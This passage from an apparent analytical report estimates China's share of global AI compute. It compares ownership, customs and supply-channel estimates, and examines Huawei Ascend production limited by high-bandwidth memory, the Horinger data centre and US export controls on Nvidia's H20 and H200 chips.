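That is 5.5 percent of 20 million H100e, close to Epoch AI's result. The H20 makes up half of the chips but only a fifth of the compute. Huawei's chips provide nearly two thirds of the compute.

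The Chinese total is small next to what American companies are now adding. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Broadcom shipped Google-designed TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI. That is nearly twice what Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025.

The estimate of China's share leaves out several Chinese chip designers. Huawei was the only one included in the ownership estimate of April 2026. Epoch AI had added Cambricon to its sales data by July, but the data still don't cover others, such as Alibaba, Baidu, Hygon, Moore Threads and MetaX. If the omitted Chinese designers had together made a quarter as much compute as Huawei in 2024 and 2025, China's share would be about 0.9 percentage points higher. Counting the chips that Microsoft and Meta design for themselves, which the data also omit, would slightly offset this increase.

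Older chips matter less. Epoch AI's Nvidia data begin in 2022, so they omit earlier sales. ChinaTalk estimates that China bought about 198,000 A100s before the export controls of October 2022, but all of them would equal only 62,000 H100e, or 0.3 percent of the world stock.

Smuggled chips are a larger omission. The world total already includes them because Nvidia sold them, but the ownership data assign them to owners outside China. Counting Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100e as Chinese-owned would raise China's share to between 8 and 9 percent. The ownership data also leave out chips rented abroad.

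Epoch AI notes that China's share has fallen over time. The chips in the table that were sold before 2025 total about 520,000 H100e. If the world stock grew 2.5- to 3.3-fold in 2025, it was 6 to 8 million H100e at the end of 2024, and China's share was roughly 6.5 to 8.5 percent. So Chinese companies more than doubled their compute in 2025, but their share of the world total still fell.

This earlier figure also suggests that the 15 percent from known supercomputers was too high. ChinaTalk estimates that about 140,000 H100e of chips were smuggled into China in 2024, which would add around 2 percentage points to China's share. Even with these chips, China would have had 8 to 11 percent a few months before Pilz and colleagues published their survey. Counting the omitted Chinese designers might close some of the gap, but it is more likely that the survey missed a larger share of the American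 cloud companies' chips than of China's.

### Where the chips went

Epoch AI estimates that 72 percent of the AI compute added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 percent to China. The estimate comes from its database of AI chip imports, introduced in October 2026 and updated in November, which combines customs records with data on domestic production. Because the world had so little AI compute before 2022, these figures are nearly the same as the shares of all installed AI compute located in each country.

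The period runs to June 2026, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that relays Epoch AI's results. It also gives the American share of the compute added in each period:

| Period | US share of new capacity |
|---|---|
| 2022 to 2024 | 60–63% a year |
| 2025 | 72% |
| First half of 2026 | 78% |

These figures come from an investment newsletter, which isn't an ideal source, but they are consistent with the rest of the data. If the world had 7 million H100e at the end of 2024 and 20 million at the end of 2025, growth of 2.5-fold a year would have brought the stock to about 32 million by June 2026. With that stock, the American shares in the table average 72 percent.

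Banyan Hill also reports that China received 18 percent of the chips but just under 10 percent of the compute. The average chip in China was therefore about half as fast as the average chip elsewhere.

Customs records can be misleading because AI chips often cross several borders. If a server enters Malaysia and then goes on to another country, counting every import would count it twice. Epoch AI's figures are for where the compute ended up, which implies some correction for re-exports. Any such correction depends on countries recording re-exports properly, which smugglers have a strong incentive to prevent.

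Trade between Malaysia and China shows how large the errors can be. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. An estimate based on Malaysia's records would therefore count most of the servers that China recorded as imports as still being in Malaysia. Neither country's records would identify chips that smugglers brought in undeclared or declared as something else.

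The missing $3.2 billion would have bought about 90,000 H100e if it all went to H100 servers at about $35,000 per chip, or up to 180,000 if it all went to Blackwell servers. Both amounts are well under 1 percent of the world's compute and much less than Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling. So even calculations based on China's import records would probably capture only part of the smuggled compute.

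But the 10 percent figure seems to include compute that the ownership count leaves out. If the world had about 32 million H100e in June 2026, 10 percent would be a little over 3 million. Chinese companies owned about 1.1 million at the end of 2025, and half of the 1.5 million Ascend chips that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026 would add at most about 0.6 million. That leaves well over a million H100e unexplained. Smuggled chips could account for much of this, and the rest could come from other Chinese designers, new legal imports or foreign-owned chips in China. The calculation is too rough to separate their contributions.

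### What Chinese companies use

ChinaTalk tried to count all the compute available to China, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, so its estimate is of use share. It added up legal imports, smuggled chips, Chinese-made chips and foreign data centres. Its total, published in April 2026, was 2.8 million H100e, with a 90 percent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

ChinaTalk describes China's 2.8 million H100e as about an eighth of the world's 20 million. The share is actually 14 percent, or about a seventh, with a range of 9 to 24 percent. But 20 million was the total at the end of 2025. If the 2.8 million figure is for April 2026, when the world probably had about 26 million, China's share was closer to 11 percent.

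A companion article by Nick Corvino instead estimated how much compute China would need to train its models and serve their users, and also got about 2.8 million H100e. The two authors compared results only after finishing. The match is encouraging, but both methods depend on very uncertain inputs, so the estimates could easily agree by luck. ChinaTalk is confident only that its number is right to within a factor of about ten.

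Rented chips made up more than a third of the total in that estimate. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* uses a newer model, but there they make up only about a fifth in November 2026. Removing a third from the April estimate leaves about 1.9 million H100e inside China, or 9 percent of 20 million. That is close to the 10 percent from customs records and the 8 to 9 percent from adding smuggled chips to the ownership count.

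All three methods therefore put roughly a tenth of the world's AI compute in China. They aren't fully independent, since ChinaTalk takes its figures for legal purchases from Epoch AI, and both groups must rely on limited evidence about smuggling. Still, because the methods agree, 8 to 10 percent is a better estimate of the share located in China than the 15 percent from known supercomputers.

### A ranking that puts the United Arab Emirates second

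The customs data make it very unlikely that the United Arab Emirates already has more AI compute installed than China, although one ranking puts the Emirates second in the world, with China far below. The United States and China together received about 82 percent of the compute added since 2022, which leaves 18 percent for all other countries. To exceed China, the Emirates alone would need more than half of that 18 percent, or about 3 million H100e.

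The ranking makes more sense if it includes planned sites. Epoch AI's cluster data, probably the source of the ranking, list both existing and planned clusters, which are easy to add together by mistake. A campus planned in Abu Dhabi is supposed to draw 5 gigawatts. At the 0.55 kilowatts per H100e that Dean expects for 2027, it would hold about 9 million H100e, eight times as many as Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025.

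The Federal Reserve charted existing and planned clusters separately, and it left China out of the chart of planned clusters because there was too little information about Chinese projects through 2030. Adding the two charts together therefore counts planned compute for other countries, but for China it counts only the existing compute that outsiders have been able to verify.

### The estimates side by side

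The table gives China's share as reported in each estimate, without adding smuggled chips or changing the dates. The use-share percentages are ChinaTalk's totals divided by 20 million H100e.

| Evidence | Kind of share | Date | United States | China | Main omissions or weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known AI supercomputers | Location | April 2025 | 75% | 15% | Covers only 10–20% of world capacity |
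| Chip sales, divided among owners | Ownership | End of 2025 | 71% for five companies | Just over 5% | Smuggled chips; Chinese designers other than Huawei |
| Customs records and domestic production | Location, compute added since 2022 | To June 2026 | 72% | About 10% | Probably misses some smuggled chips |
| Customs records and domestic production | Location, new capacity | First half of 2026 | 78% | – | Reported second-hand |
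| All supply channels, including rental abroad | Use | April 2026 | – | 14% (range 9–24%) | Little evidence on smuggling and rental |

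## How much AI compute can China make for itself?

Chinese-made chips will probably supply 3 to 4 percent of the AI compute that the world adds in 2026. About a tenth of the world's installed compute is in China, which means that much of China's compute has to come from foreign chips. Huawei's Ascend line accounts for about four fifths of Chinese output, and a shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) keeps Huawei from making more.

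### What an Ascend chip needs

Huawei's Ascend AI chips need logic dies, memory and the packaging that joins them. A die is a piece of silicon cut from a wafer, and the logic dies do the arithmetic. The Ascend 910B has one logic die and four stacks of memory. The 910C, Huawei's main AI chip in 2025, has two logic dies and eight stacks of memory.

Huawei got most of its early dies from TSMC, even though US rules bar TSMC from making advanced AI chips for Huawei. The Chinese firm Sophgo placed the orders, which Epoch AI values at about $500 million. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that Huawei received more than 2.9 million dies this way. According to *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025), TSMC has since stopped supplying Sophgo and maintains that it followed the rules.

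Those dies could have supplied every Ascend of 2024 and 2025. Patel and colleagues count 507,000 Ascends in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs. If all the 2024 chips were 910Bs, the chips from both years contain about 2 million dies. Even if packaging ruined one die in five, Huawei would have needed about 2.5 million. These shipments are therefore poor evidence of how many chips the Chinese manufacturer SMIC can make. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire suspects that SMIC made few or none of the 910Bs and 910Cs, but Patel and colleagues think it supplied some of them.

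SMIC's best process fits about half as many transistors into a square millimetre as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin. Export controls on lithography machines will probably keep it at that disadvantage until at least 2030. SMIC also wastes more silicon and takes longer to make chips. Blablová and Rahman report that fewer than half of its 7-nanometre dies work, compared with about 90 percent at TSMC. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* cites a JP Morgan estimate that a SMIC-made Ascend takes eight months from blank wafer to finished chip, compared with three months for similar chips at TSMC.

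Despite all this, SMIC can probably make enough dies. A standard wafer has room for about 80 dies of the 910C's size. If 40 percent of them work, each wafer yields 32 good dies, enough for 16 chips. Patel and colleagues expect SMIC's advanced production lines to process about 60,000 wafers a month in 2026. A tenth of that capacity would give Huawei enough dies for more than a million 910Cs a year.

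Huawei has also made its dies smaller, probably because a small die is less likely to contain a defect. The 910C has two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, while the new Ascend 950 has two of about 400. Smaller dies should give SMIC more working dies per wafer, but they reduce the newer chip's rated performance to 0.5 H100e, compared with nearly 0.8 for the 910C.

### Why memory is the limit

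The high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in most Ascend chips so far came from South Korea. The United States announced controls on HBM exports on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by the end of that month. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung sold China 11.4 million HBM stacks, 7 million of them between the announcement and that deadline. China obtained about 13 million stacks from all suppliers, enough for 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs.

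Epoch AI estimated how much of the memory stockpile was left for 2026. It assumed that Huawei got 80 percent of the stacks, or 10.4 million. By the end of 2025, Huawei had made roughly 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs, which together hold 6.1 million stacks. Epoch AI assumed that a fifth of packages fail, so making these chips would have used about 7.6 million stacks. The remaining 2.8 million would make another 280,000 910Cs at the same failure rate. Some of the 2025 chips used smuggled memory, which saved enough of the stockpile for 150,000 more.

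Once the stockpile is gone, Huawei depends on smuggled memory and on Chinese manufacturers, mainly CXMT. Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to produce about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. They estimated that Huawei could make more than 5 million if memory were not a constraint. They also wrote that Chinese trade negotiators had asked Washington to relax its controls on HBM but hadn't asked for access to TSMC or to lithography machines.

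Even the CXMT forecast may have been optimistic. CXMT planned to begin limited production of HBM3E, a recent generation of the memory, only at the end of 2026. About 20 to 30 percent of its output was usable, compared with around 70 percent at the Korean market leader SK Hynix, according to a Reuters report based on unnamed sources and carried in The Standard's *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* found that no Chinese company could yet make HBM in volume. Huawei sells chips with what it calls its own HBM but doesn't disclose who makes it.

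Rising prices are another sign of a shortage. Huawei raised its quoted price for the 950DT, the version of the 950 with the fastest memory, by 20 to 50 percent in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000), according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026). Epoch AI had assumed a price of about $20,000. At the higher price, the chip offers about a sixth as much arithmetic per dollar as Nvidia's B300.

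### The estimate for 2026

Epoch AI arrived at its estimate of 1.5 million Ascends for 2026, nearly twice the 2025 figure, by adding up the chips that each source of memory could support. The H100e figures for each row here are approximate, calculated from the chips' rated speeds:

| Chip | Number | Source of memory | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Probably Chinese, slower than HBM | 380,000 |
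| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Mainly the Samsung stockpile | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | HBM from CXMT and the smaller Chinese maker XMC | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled foreign HBM | 40,000 |
| **Total** | **1.5 million** | | **880,000** |

Nvidia's 5.9 million chips for the same year are equivalent to 23 million H100e, so Huawei's output is just under 4 percent of Nvidia's. That share reaches 6 percent at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals.

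Half of Huawei's chips appear to be unaffected by the HBM shortage. The 950PR seems to use something close to LPDDR, the cheaper memory found in phones and laptops, which CXMT already makes in large quantities. Epoch AI infers this partly from a purported photograph of the chip, in which the memory sits too far from the logic dies to be HBM. The 950PR moves only 1.6 terabytes a second to and from memory, compared with 4 for the 950DT. It is designed for the stage of inference in which a model processes its prompt, which needs a lot of arithmetic but less memory traffic than generating the answer.

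Patel and colleagues predicted that, without smuggling, Huawei would make fewer chips in 2026 than in 2025. They dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading models, so they didn't expect a chip like the 950PR to matter. But they were roughly right about chips with HBM. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output of these falls from about 800,000 to 750,000, even with the stockpile and smuggled memory.

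The least certain part of the estimate is probably the 240,000 950DTs with Chinese HBM, because CXMT and XMC seem to be producing so little of it. Without those chips, Huawei's output would drop to about 760,000 H100e, or 3.3 percent of Nvidia's. The estimate of smuggled memory is also highly speculative, as Epoch AI acknowledges, but it affects an even smaller part of the total.

Huawei's revenue forecast suggests about half as many chips as Epoch AI estimates. The company expects about $12 billion from AI processors in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. Selling 750,000 chips at $16,000 each, roughly the price of a 910B, would bring in that much. This is weak evidence, because the forecast was based on orders already received and might not include chips that Huawei keeps for its own data centres. The Wall Street Journal has reported that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million chips.

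In 2025 Huawei made 530,000 H100e, or 4 percent of the roughly 13 million added worldwide. If the world's stock again grows 2.5-fold in 2026, it will rise by about 30 million H100e, and Huawei will have made around 3 percent of that. Its share of new compute would then fall even as its output grows by two thirds.

### What Chinese memory alone could support

Much of this production will be hard to repeat once the stockpile runs out, because about 43 percent of the compute in the 2026 estimate comes from chips with foreign memory. Epoch AI projects that if Huawei has only Chinese HBM, its output will stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's or less through 2028. In that year, Huawei would make about a million H100e and Nvidia nearly a hundred million.

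Over that period, the gap comes to depend less on memory supply and more on how much arithmetic the chips do per gigabyte of memory. In 2026 Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese suppliers can give Huawei, and its chips do 2.7 times as much arithmetic per gigabyte as Huawei's, so the overall gap is nearly 200-fold. Epoch AI expects CXMT to increase its HBM production from 30,000 to 100,000 wafers a month by 2028, and Nvidia's advantage in memory shrinks to 11-fold. But Nvidia's chips will then do about nine times as much arithmetic per gigabyte, so the overall gap is still about 100-fold.

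The 1 percent projection leaves out Huawei's 950PR, whose memory is probably Chinese but isn't HBM. In 2026, the 950PRs and the 950DTs with Chinese HBM would together provide about 500,000 H100e, or 2.2 percent of Nvidia's output. The projection also excludes smuggled memory. Epoch AI calculated that if Huawei smuggled ten times its domestic supply of HBM in 2028, a trade worth over $40 billion, its output would still reach only 11 percent of Nvidia's.

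Chinese memory production could make a larger difference by 2030. In an optimistic scenario, where Chinese companies process 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026, Huawei might make 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030. That would be 12 to 18 percent of what Nvidia is expected to make in 2028. Epoch AI calls this calculation much rougher than its others, partly because Huawei hasn't published specifications for the chip it would make.

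### Chips, dies and H100-equivalents

Published figures for Huawei's output differ by a factor of four for 2025 and even more for 2026:

| Estimate | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | 200,000 | – | – |
| McGuire, central case | 400,000 | 1 million | 2 million |
| McGuire, high case | 800,000 | 2 million | 4 million |
| Patel and colleagues | 805,000 | 250,000–300,000 | – |
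| Epoch AI | 800,000 | 1.5 million | – |

Patel and colleagues' 2026 figure counts only chips with HBM from CXMT, while Epoch AI's counts chips with HBM from any source. The estimates are much closer than they look, because Epoch AI expects 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM.

Chip counts can also be confusing because some count dies and others count packages, which may hold more than one die. A 910B has one die and a 910C has two, so the 2.9 million dies from TSMC are enough for 2.9 million 910Bs or 1.45 million 910Cs. Either way, they amount to a little over 1 million H100e. Nvidia has also used both units. It announced its Rubin rack as the NVL144, counting dies, and later renamed it the NVL72, counting packages.

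McGuire says SemiAnalysis forecast up to 1.5 million dies for 2025 but only 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis expected SMIC to make nearly 2.5 million dies that year, enough for almost 1.5 million chips (1 million 910Cs and almost 500,000 910Bs). They expected 805,000 finished chips in 2025, and their figure closest to McGuire's is for 2026. McGuire may have used an earlier SemiAnalysis estimate. His deliberately aggressive assumption for 2025 matches what Patel and colleagues and Epoch AI consider most likely.

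Patel and colleagues say the Commerce Department's figure is far too low, and Huawei's own deployment claims give them some support. By September 2026 Huawei had installed more than 1,000 "supernodes" built from 910Cs, according to City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up*. If each has the full 384 chips, they contain at least 384,000 910Cs. Some of those chips would have been made in 2024 or 2026, and nobody outside Huawei seems to have checked the claim, but Huawei would have had difficulty reaching that total if it had made only 200,000 chips of all kinds in 2025.

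These disagreements matter less for China's share of world compute than the chip counts suggest. In McGuire's high case, Huawei produces 5 percent as much compute as Nvidia in 2025, 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. In his central case, the 2027 figure is 1 percent. He calculates that even if Huawei made a hundred times as many chips by 2027, it would produce less than half as much compute as Nvidia.

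### Huawei's roadmap

Huawei's next chip, the Ascend 960DT, is now due in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters earlier than planned, and the 960PR is due in the third quarter, according to Global Times' *Huawei unveils Ascend 960 SuperPoD as AI computing demand grows*. The 960 should be about twice as fast as the 950, which would make it roughly equal to an H100. Huawei plans to release the Ascend 970 in 2028 and the 980 in 2029.

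Nvidia's chips are improving faster than Huawei's. The B300 is rated at nearly seven times the speed of Huawei's Ascend 950 in 4-bit arithmetic, and Epoch AI expects the gap between the companies' best chips to reach about 17.5-fold in 2027. The Ascend 970 would be the first Huawei chip to come close to the B200, which Nvidia released in late 2024, so Huawei would be about four years behind.

SMIC's processes will improve only slightly before the Ascend 970, so Huawei has to get most of its gains by putting more silicon in each package. It plans to stack logic dies in the longer term. Epoch AI doesn't expect an Ascend with stacked logic until 2030, two years after Nvidia's first.

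An earlier release also won't increase output much unless Huawei finds more memory. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) relays a report by The Information, which Stan's outlet hadn't verified, that Huawei has told some customers the 960DT will mostly use Samsung and SK Hynix memory because Chinese companies can't make enough. Huawei has reportedly asked some of them to find the memory themselves. If the report is right, US enforcement and the black market will affect how many 960DTs Huawei can sell at least as much as its own engineering does.

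### Other Chinese designers

The Huawei figures leave out Cambricon, Hygon, Alibaba, Baidu and the other Chinese designers, for which output estimates are much sparser. Epoch AI puts Huawei's share of Chinese AI compute production at 80 percent, which would leave about 220,000 H100e for the other designers in 2026. The national total would then be 1.1 million H100e, just under 5 percent of Nvidia's output and between 3 and 4 percent of the world's new compute.

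The 80 percent figure is an assumption that Epoch AI uses to divide up smuggled memory, and it could easily be wrong. If the other designers made as much compute as Huawei, China would produce about 1.8 million H100e in 2026, or 6 percent of the world's new compute. This is the most favourable of these calculations.

Some signs suggest that the smaller chip designers are growing. The Chinese delivery company Meituan announced in June 2026 that it had trained a model on 50,000 domestic chips, according to Outlook Business' *DeepSeek Bets On 160,000 Huawei Chips To Power AI Push*. JD Cloud and Moore Threads plan a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, according to Global Times. DeepSeek is reportedly developing its own inference chip with SMIC.

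But these companies need many of the same inputs as Huawei. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM will fall from 75 percent in 2026 to 65 percent in 2028 as its rivals expand. China Economic Review reports that Cambricon, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX have all raised their prices along with Huawei, which suggests that they face the same shortage. Until China makes more memory, designers of HBM-based chips will expand production partly by taking memory that others would have used.

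### Large systems and plentiful power

Huawei compensates for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 system links 384 of its 910C chips, for a total of about 300,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, compared with about 162,000 trillion for a rack of 72 B200s. A customer who needs one very fast system can therefore get nearly twice as much rated computing power within a single high-speed network from Huawei.

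Linking the 384 chips into one system doesn't increase the amount of compute in China, because they count as about 300 H100e whether they are linked or in separate servers. A fast network can help them run closer to their rated speed, particularly for models that spread many specialised components over many chips. But the system uses more than five times as many chips as Nvidia's, and Huawei has a limited supply.

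CloudMatrix also draws nearly four times as much power as Nvidia's comparable system, or about twice as much per operation, according to Tom's Hardware. China can afford this more easily than most countries because electricity is cheap in regions such as Inner Mongolia. Plentiful power lets Chinese companies run inefficient chips that others might reject, but they are currently short of chips.

Huawei's next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, is a bigger engineering risk. It is supposed to connect up to 8,192 chips, but Epoch AI doubts that they can all exchange data at full speed at the same time. Traffic between distant chips has to share parts of the network, so performance will depend on how well the software keeps communication between nearby chips. Huawei hasn't published the measurements that would settle this. All the 950DT chips in Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 would fill only 39 of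 these systems.

### Performance in use

In DeepSeek's tests, the 910C performed about 60 percent as well as an H100, compared with nearly 80 percent based on their specifications. If all of Huawei's chips fell short by the same proportion, and Nvidia's didn't, Huawei's 2026 output would equal about 670,000 H100e instead of 880,000.

Much of the shortfall probably comes from software. According to Blablová and Rahman, developers have complained that CANN, Huawei's equivalent of Nvidia's CUDA programming tools, is unstable and poorly documented. Huawei has sent engineers to customers such as Baidu and Tencent to help them move their code. Blablová and Rahman also looked at 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 and found that developers had trained over 90 percent of them on Western chips. Some of that reflects how few Chinese chips were available, so the figure is an imperfect measure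 of their quality.

The more recent evidence on running models is more favorable to Huawei. In late 2026 DeepSeek published the software it uses to serve its V4.1 Flash model on Ascend chips and reported that a 950DT delivered 30 to 40 percent of a B200's performance, according to *華為新 AI 晶片訂單爆發 昇騰 950DT 交貨已排到明年下半年*, a report by the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. The 950DT has only 22 percent of the B200's rated arithmetic speed but half its memory bandwidth, so a result between the two is plausible for inference.

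On that measure a 950DT would be worth 0.7 to 0.9 H100e, above its rated 0.5. DeepSeek had tuned its software closely to the chip, and its figures are not an independent test. The advantage wouldn't apply to the 950PR, which has much slower memory. Counting the 320,000 950DTs at 0.9 instead of 0.5 would raise Huawei's output for 2026 to about 1 million H100e, or 4.4 percent of Nvidia's.

Training is still harder to judge. Meituan's model shows that a large training run on Chinese chips is possible, but not how efficient the run was. Huawei's training systems based on the 950DT were in testing in early December 2026, with volume deliveries due around the turn of the year. H100e figures therefore probably overstate what Huawei's chips can do in training and may understate what the 950DT can do in inference.

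### Horinger and the DeepSeek order

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, offers a partial check on the production figures. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that it had 81,000 H100e in November 2026, using 910Bs and 910Cs. The researchers dated each building from satellite images. They looked for finished structures and for cooling equipment in use, which shows up as coloured streaks over spinning fans or as water vapour above the towers:

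| Date | Building brought into operation | Total H100e |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Building 1 | 19,000 |
| May 2026 | Building 4 | 41,000 |
| August 2026 | Building 5 | 81,000 |
| December 2026 (projected) | Building 2 | 104,000 |
| February 2028 (projected) | Building 6 | 141,000 |

Satellite images don't show the chips, so Epoch AI estimates power from the cooling equipment and combines that with company disclosures and information about which chips were available at the time. For Building 6, it starts from a reported capacity of 100,000 chips, assumes they will be 950DTs, and multiplies by 76 percent, the reported share of racks occupied in the area. That gives about 38,000 H100 equivalents.

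Horinger shows that Huawei can fill large buildings with its own chips, but the site is too small to confirm the national total. Huawei's estimated output for 2026 would fill about eleven sites the size of Horinger. Horinger has about 7 percent of the compute of Colossus 2, which implies that the American site has about 1.2 million H100e, more compute than all the chips Huawei is expected to make in 2026 would provide.

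Horinger's computing equipment uses 170 megawatts, or about 2.1 kilowatts per H100e, which is nearly four times the world average in Dean's model for 2027.

DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs at a data centre it is building in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). Together they would provide about 81,000 H100e, the same as Horinger in November 2026. The chips would be only part of a campus of roughly one gigawatt at Ulanqab, which could begin partial operation in late 2027 or early 2028, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*. The reported plans come from unnamed sources, and DeepSeek hasn't confirmed them.

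DeepSeek reportedly plans to run its models on the chips and has no current plans to train on them, although Huawei designed the 950DT for training as well. The order is large compared with what Huawei can deliver. Outlook Business, citing Bloomberg, reports that memory shortages could limit production of the 950DT to the low hundreds of thousands in 2026, which is consistent with Epoch AI's figure of 320,000. Filling DeepSeek's order at once would take half of those chips, and Huawei has other customers to supply, so delivery could take more than a year. By December 2026, some companies that had just ordered Ascends faced a wait until the second half of 2027.

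## What did export controls and the reversals over the H20 and H200 change?

US export controls have kept nearly all of Nvidia's fastest chips off the legal market in China since late 2023. The policy reversals that followed changed China's compute much less. Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20 chips, equivalent to 224,000 H100s, before Washington stopped the sales in April 2025. Washington allowed them again that July, but hardly anyone in China bought the chip. By late October 2026, Chinese companies had probably received fewer than 100,000 of the much faster H200, mainly because Beijing held back imports.

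### Two kinds of control

The United States restricts China's access to finished AI chips and to the tools and memory that Chinese companies would need to make their own. The two kinds of control depend on each other, because a ban on Nvidia's chips gives Chinese designers more customers, while the limits on tools and memory keep them from supplying those customers.

The October 2022 rule introduced controls on both chips and chipmaking tools. A chip needed a licence if it had a processing performance of at least 4,800, in the unit now called TPP, and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100 was just above the first limit and exactly at the second, so Nvidia slowed its connection to 400 gigabytes a second and sold it in China as the A800. It did the same with the H100, which became the H800. The H800 was worse for large training runs, where chips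 exchange a lot of data, but it kept the H100's full rated arithmetic speed and so counts as one H100e.

For chipmaking, the 2022 rule covered equipment used to make both processors at about 14 nanometres or below and advanced memory chips. Chinese factories could keep the machines they already had.

In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped connection speed from the chip rule and added performance density, which is total processing performance (TPP) divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A data-centre chip now needs a licence if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density is at least 5.92. The density test stops a company from splitting one fast processor into several small ones to avoid the rule. A lower tier covers chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at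 least 3.2.

In December 2024, the US extended its export controls to high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and more kinds of chipmaking equipment. The HBM control applies to stacks that move more than 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre, which included essentially all the HBM in production at the time. It now limits Huawei's output more than any other control.

But the HBM rule doesn't cover memory already packaged with a processor, which falls under the limits for finished chips. An H20 or H200 contains six stacks of HBM, so each legal sale also delivers memory that a Chinese chip designer couldn't import separately.

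### How the H20 fits under the limits

Nvidia designed the H20 around the 2023 thresholds. It has a TPP of 2,368, just below 2,400, and a density of about 2.9, just below 3.2. The rule set no limit on memory speed or on connections between chips, and Nvidia gave the H20 plenty of both:

| Chip | TPP | TPP per mm² | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Connection to other chips (GB/s) | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
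| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 2.0 | 600 | 0.3 |
| H800 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 3.35 | 400 | 1.0 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 4.0 | 900 | 0.15 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 4.8 | 900 | 1.0 |

The H20 does 15 percent as much arithmetic per second as an H100 but moves 19 percent more data to and from memory. That makes it poor for training and quite good for generating text. A chip can read the model's weights once to produce a token for each of many users, but it has to do separate arithmetic for each user. Memory speed therefore limits how fast the chip generates text when it serves few users, and arithmetic speed becomes the limit when it serves many.

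Suppose a model has 50 billion weights of one byte each, and each token takes two operations per weight. An H20 can read the weights 80 times a second and an H100 can read them 67 times. Arithmetic limits the H20 to 2,960 tokens a second and the H100 to 19,790. The upper limits on their output are then:

| Users served at once | H20 (tokens per second) | H100 (tokens per second) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 67 |
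| 16 | 1,280 | 1,070 |
| 44 | 2,960 | 2,950 |
| 64 | 2,960 | 4,290 |
| 256 | 2,960 | 17,150 |

The H20 is slightly faster up to about 44 users, and the H100 pulls far ahead after that. Real servers don't reach these limits. They also have to read each user's stored conversation from memory, which favours the H20 when conversations are long.

The H20's value in inference therefore depends on how a company uses it. The 1.5 million H20s in China have as much memory bandwidth as about 1.8 million H100s, eight times their H100e rating, but a company that serves many users per chip would get much less than that from them. A share calculated in H100e still understates how much these chips add to China's capacity to run models, though it is a fair guide to how much they add for training.

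### April to November 2025

In April 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence indefinitely to sell the H20 to China. The Commerce Department also required licences for AMD's MI308 and equivalent chips. Nellis and Freifeld reported in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* that the H20's fast connections had raised concerns that Chinese companies could use it to build supercomputers. The new requirement addressed memory speed and connection speed, which the 2023 thresholds had left out.

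Nvidia expected to write off $5.5 billion in H20 inventory and purchase commitments. The final charge was $4.5 billion, because it could reuse some of the materials. Nvidia also expected to lose about $8 billion in H20 sales in the following quarter. At roughly $12,000 per chip, those sales would have covered 670,000 chips, or 100,000 H100 equivalents.

If sales had continued at that pace for the rest of 2025, Chinese companies would have added about 250,000 H100e and ended the year with about 6.7 percent of the world's compute instead of 5.5 percent. So the April decision probably reduced their share, at least until Beijing began to discourage purchases.

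The US government reversed itself after three months. In July 2025 Nvidia announced that the government had assured it of licences for the H20. In August the Trump administration said Nvidia and AMD could sell such chips to approved Chinese buyers if they gave the government 15 percent of the proceeds. But later that month Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said the government had not published a regulation to that effect (Fortune, 2025). Nvidia sold no H20s to China in the quarter ending in July, but thought it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion worth in the next quarter if "geopolitical" issues were resolved.

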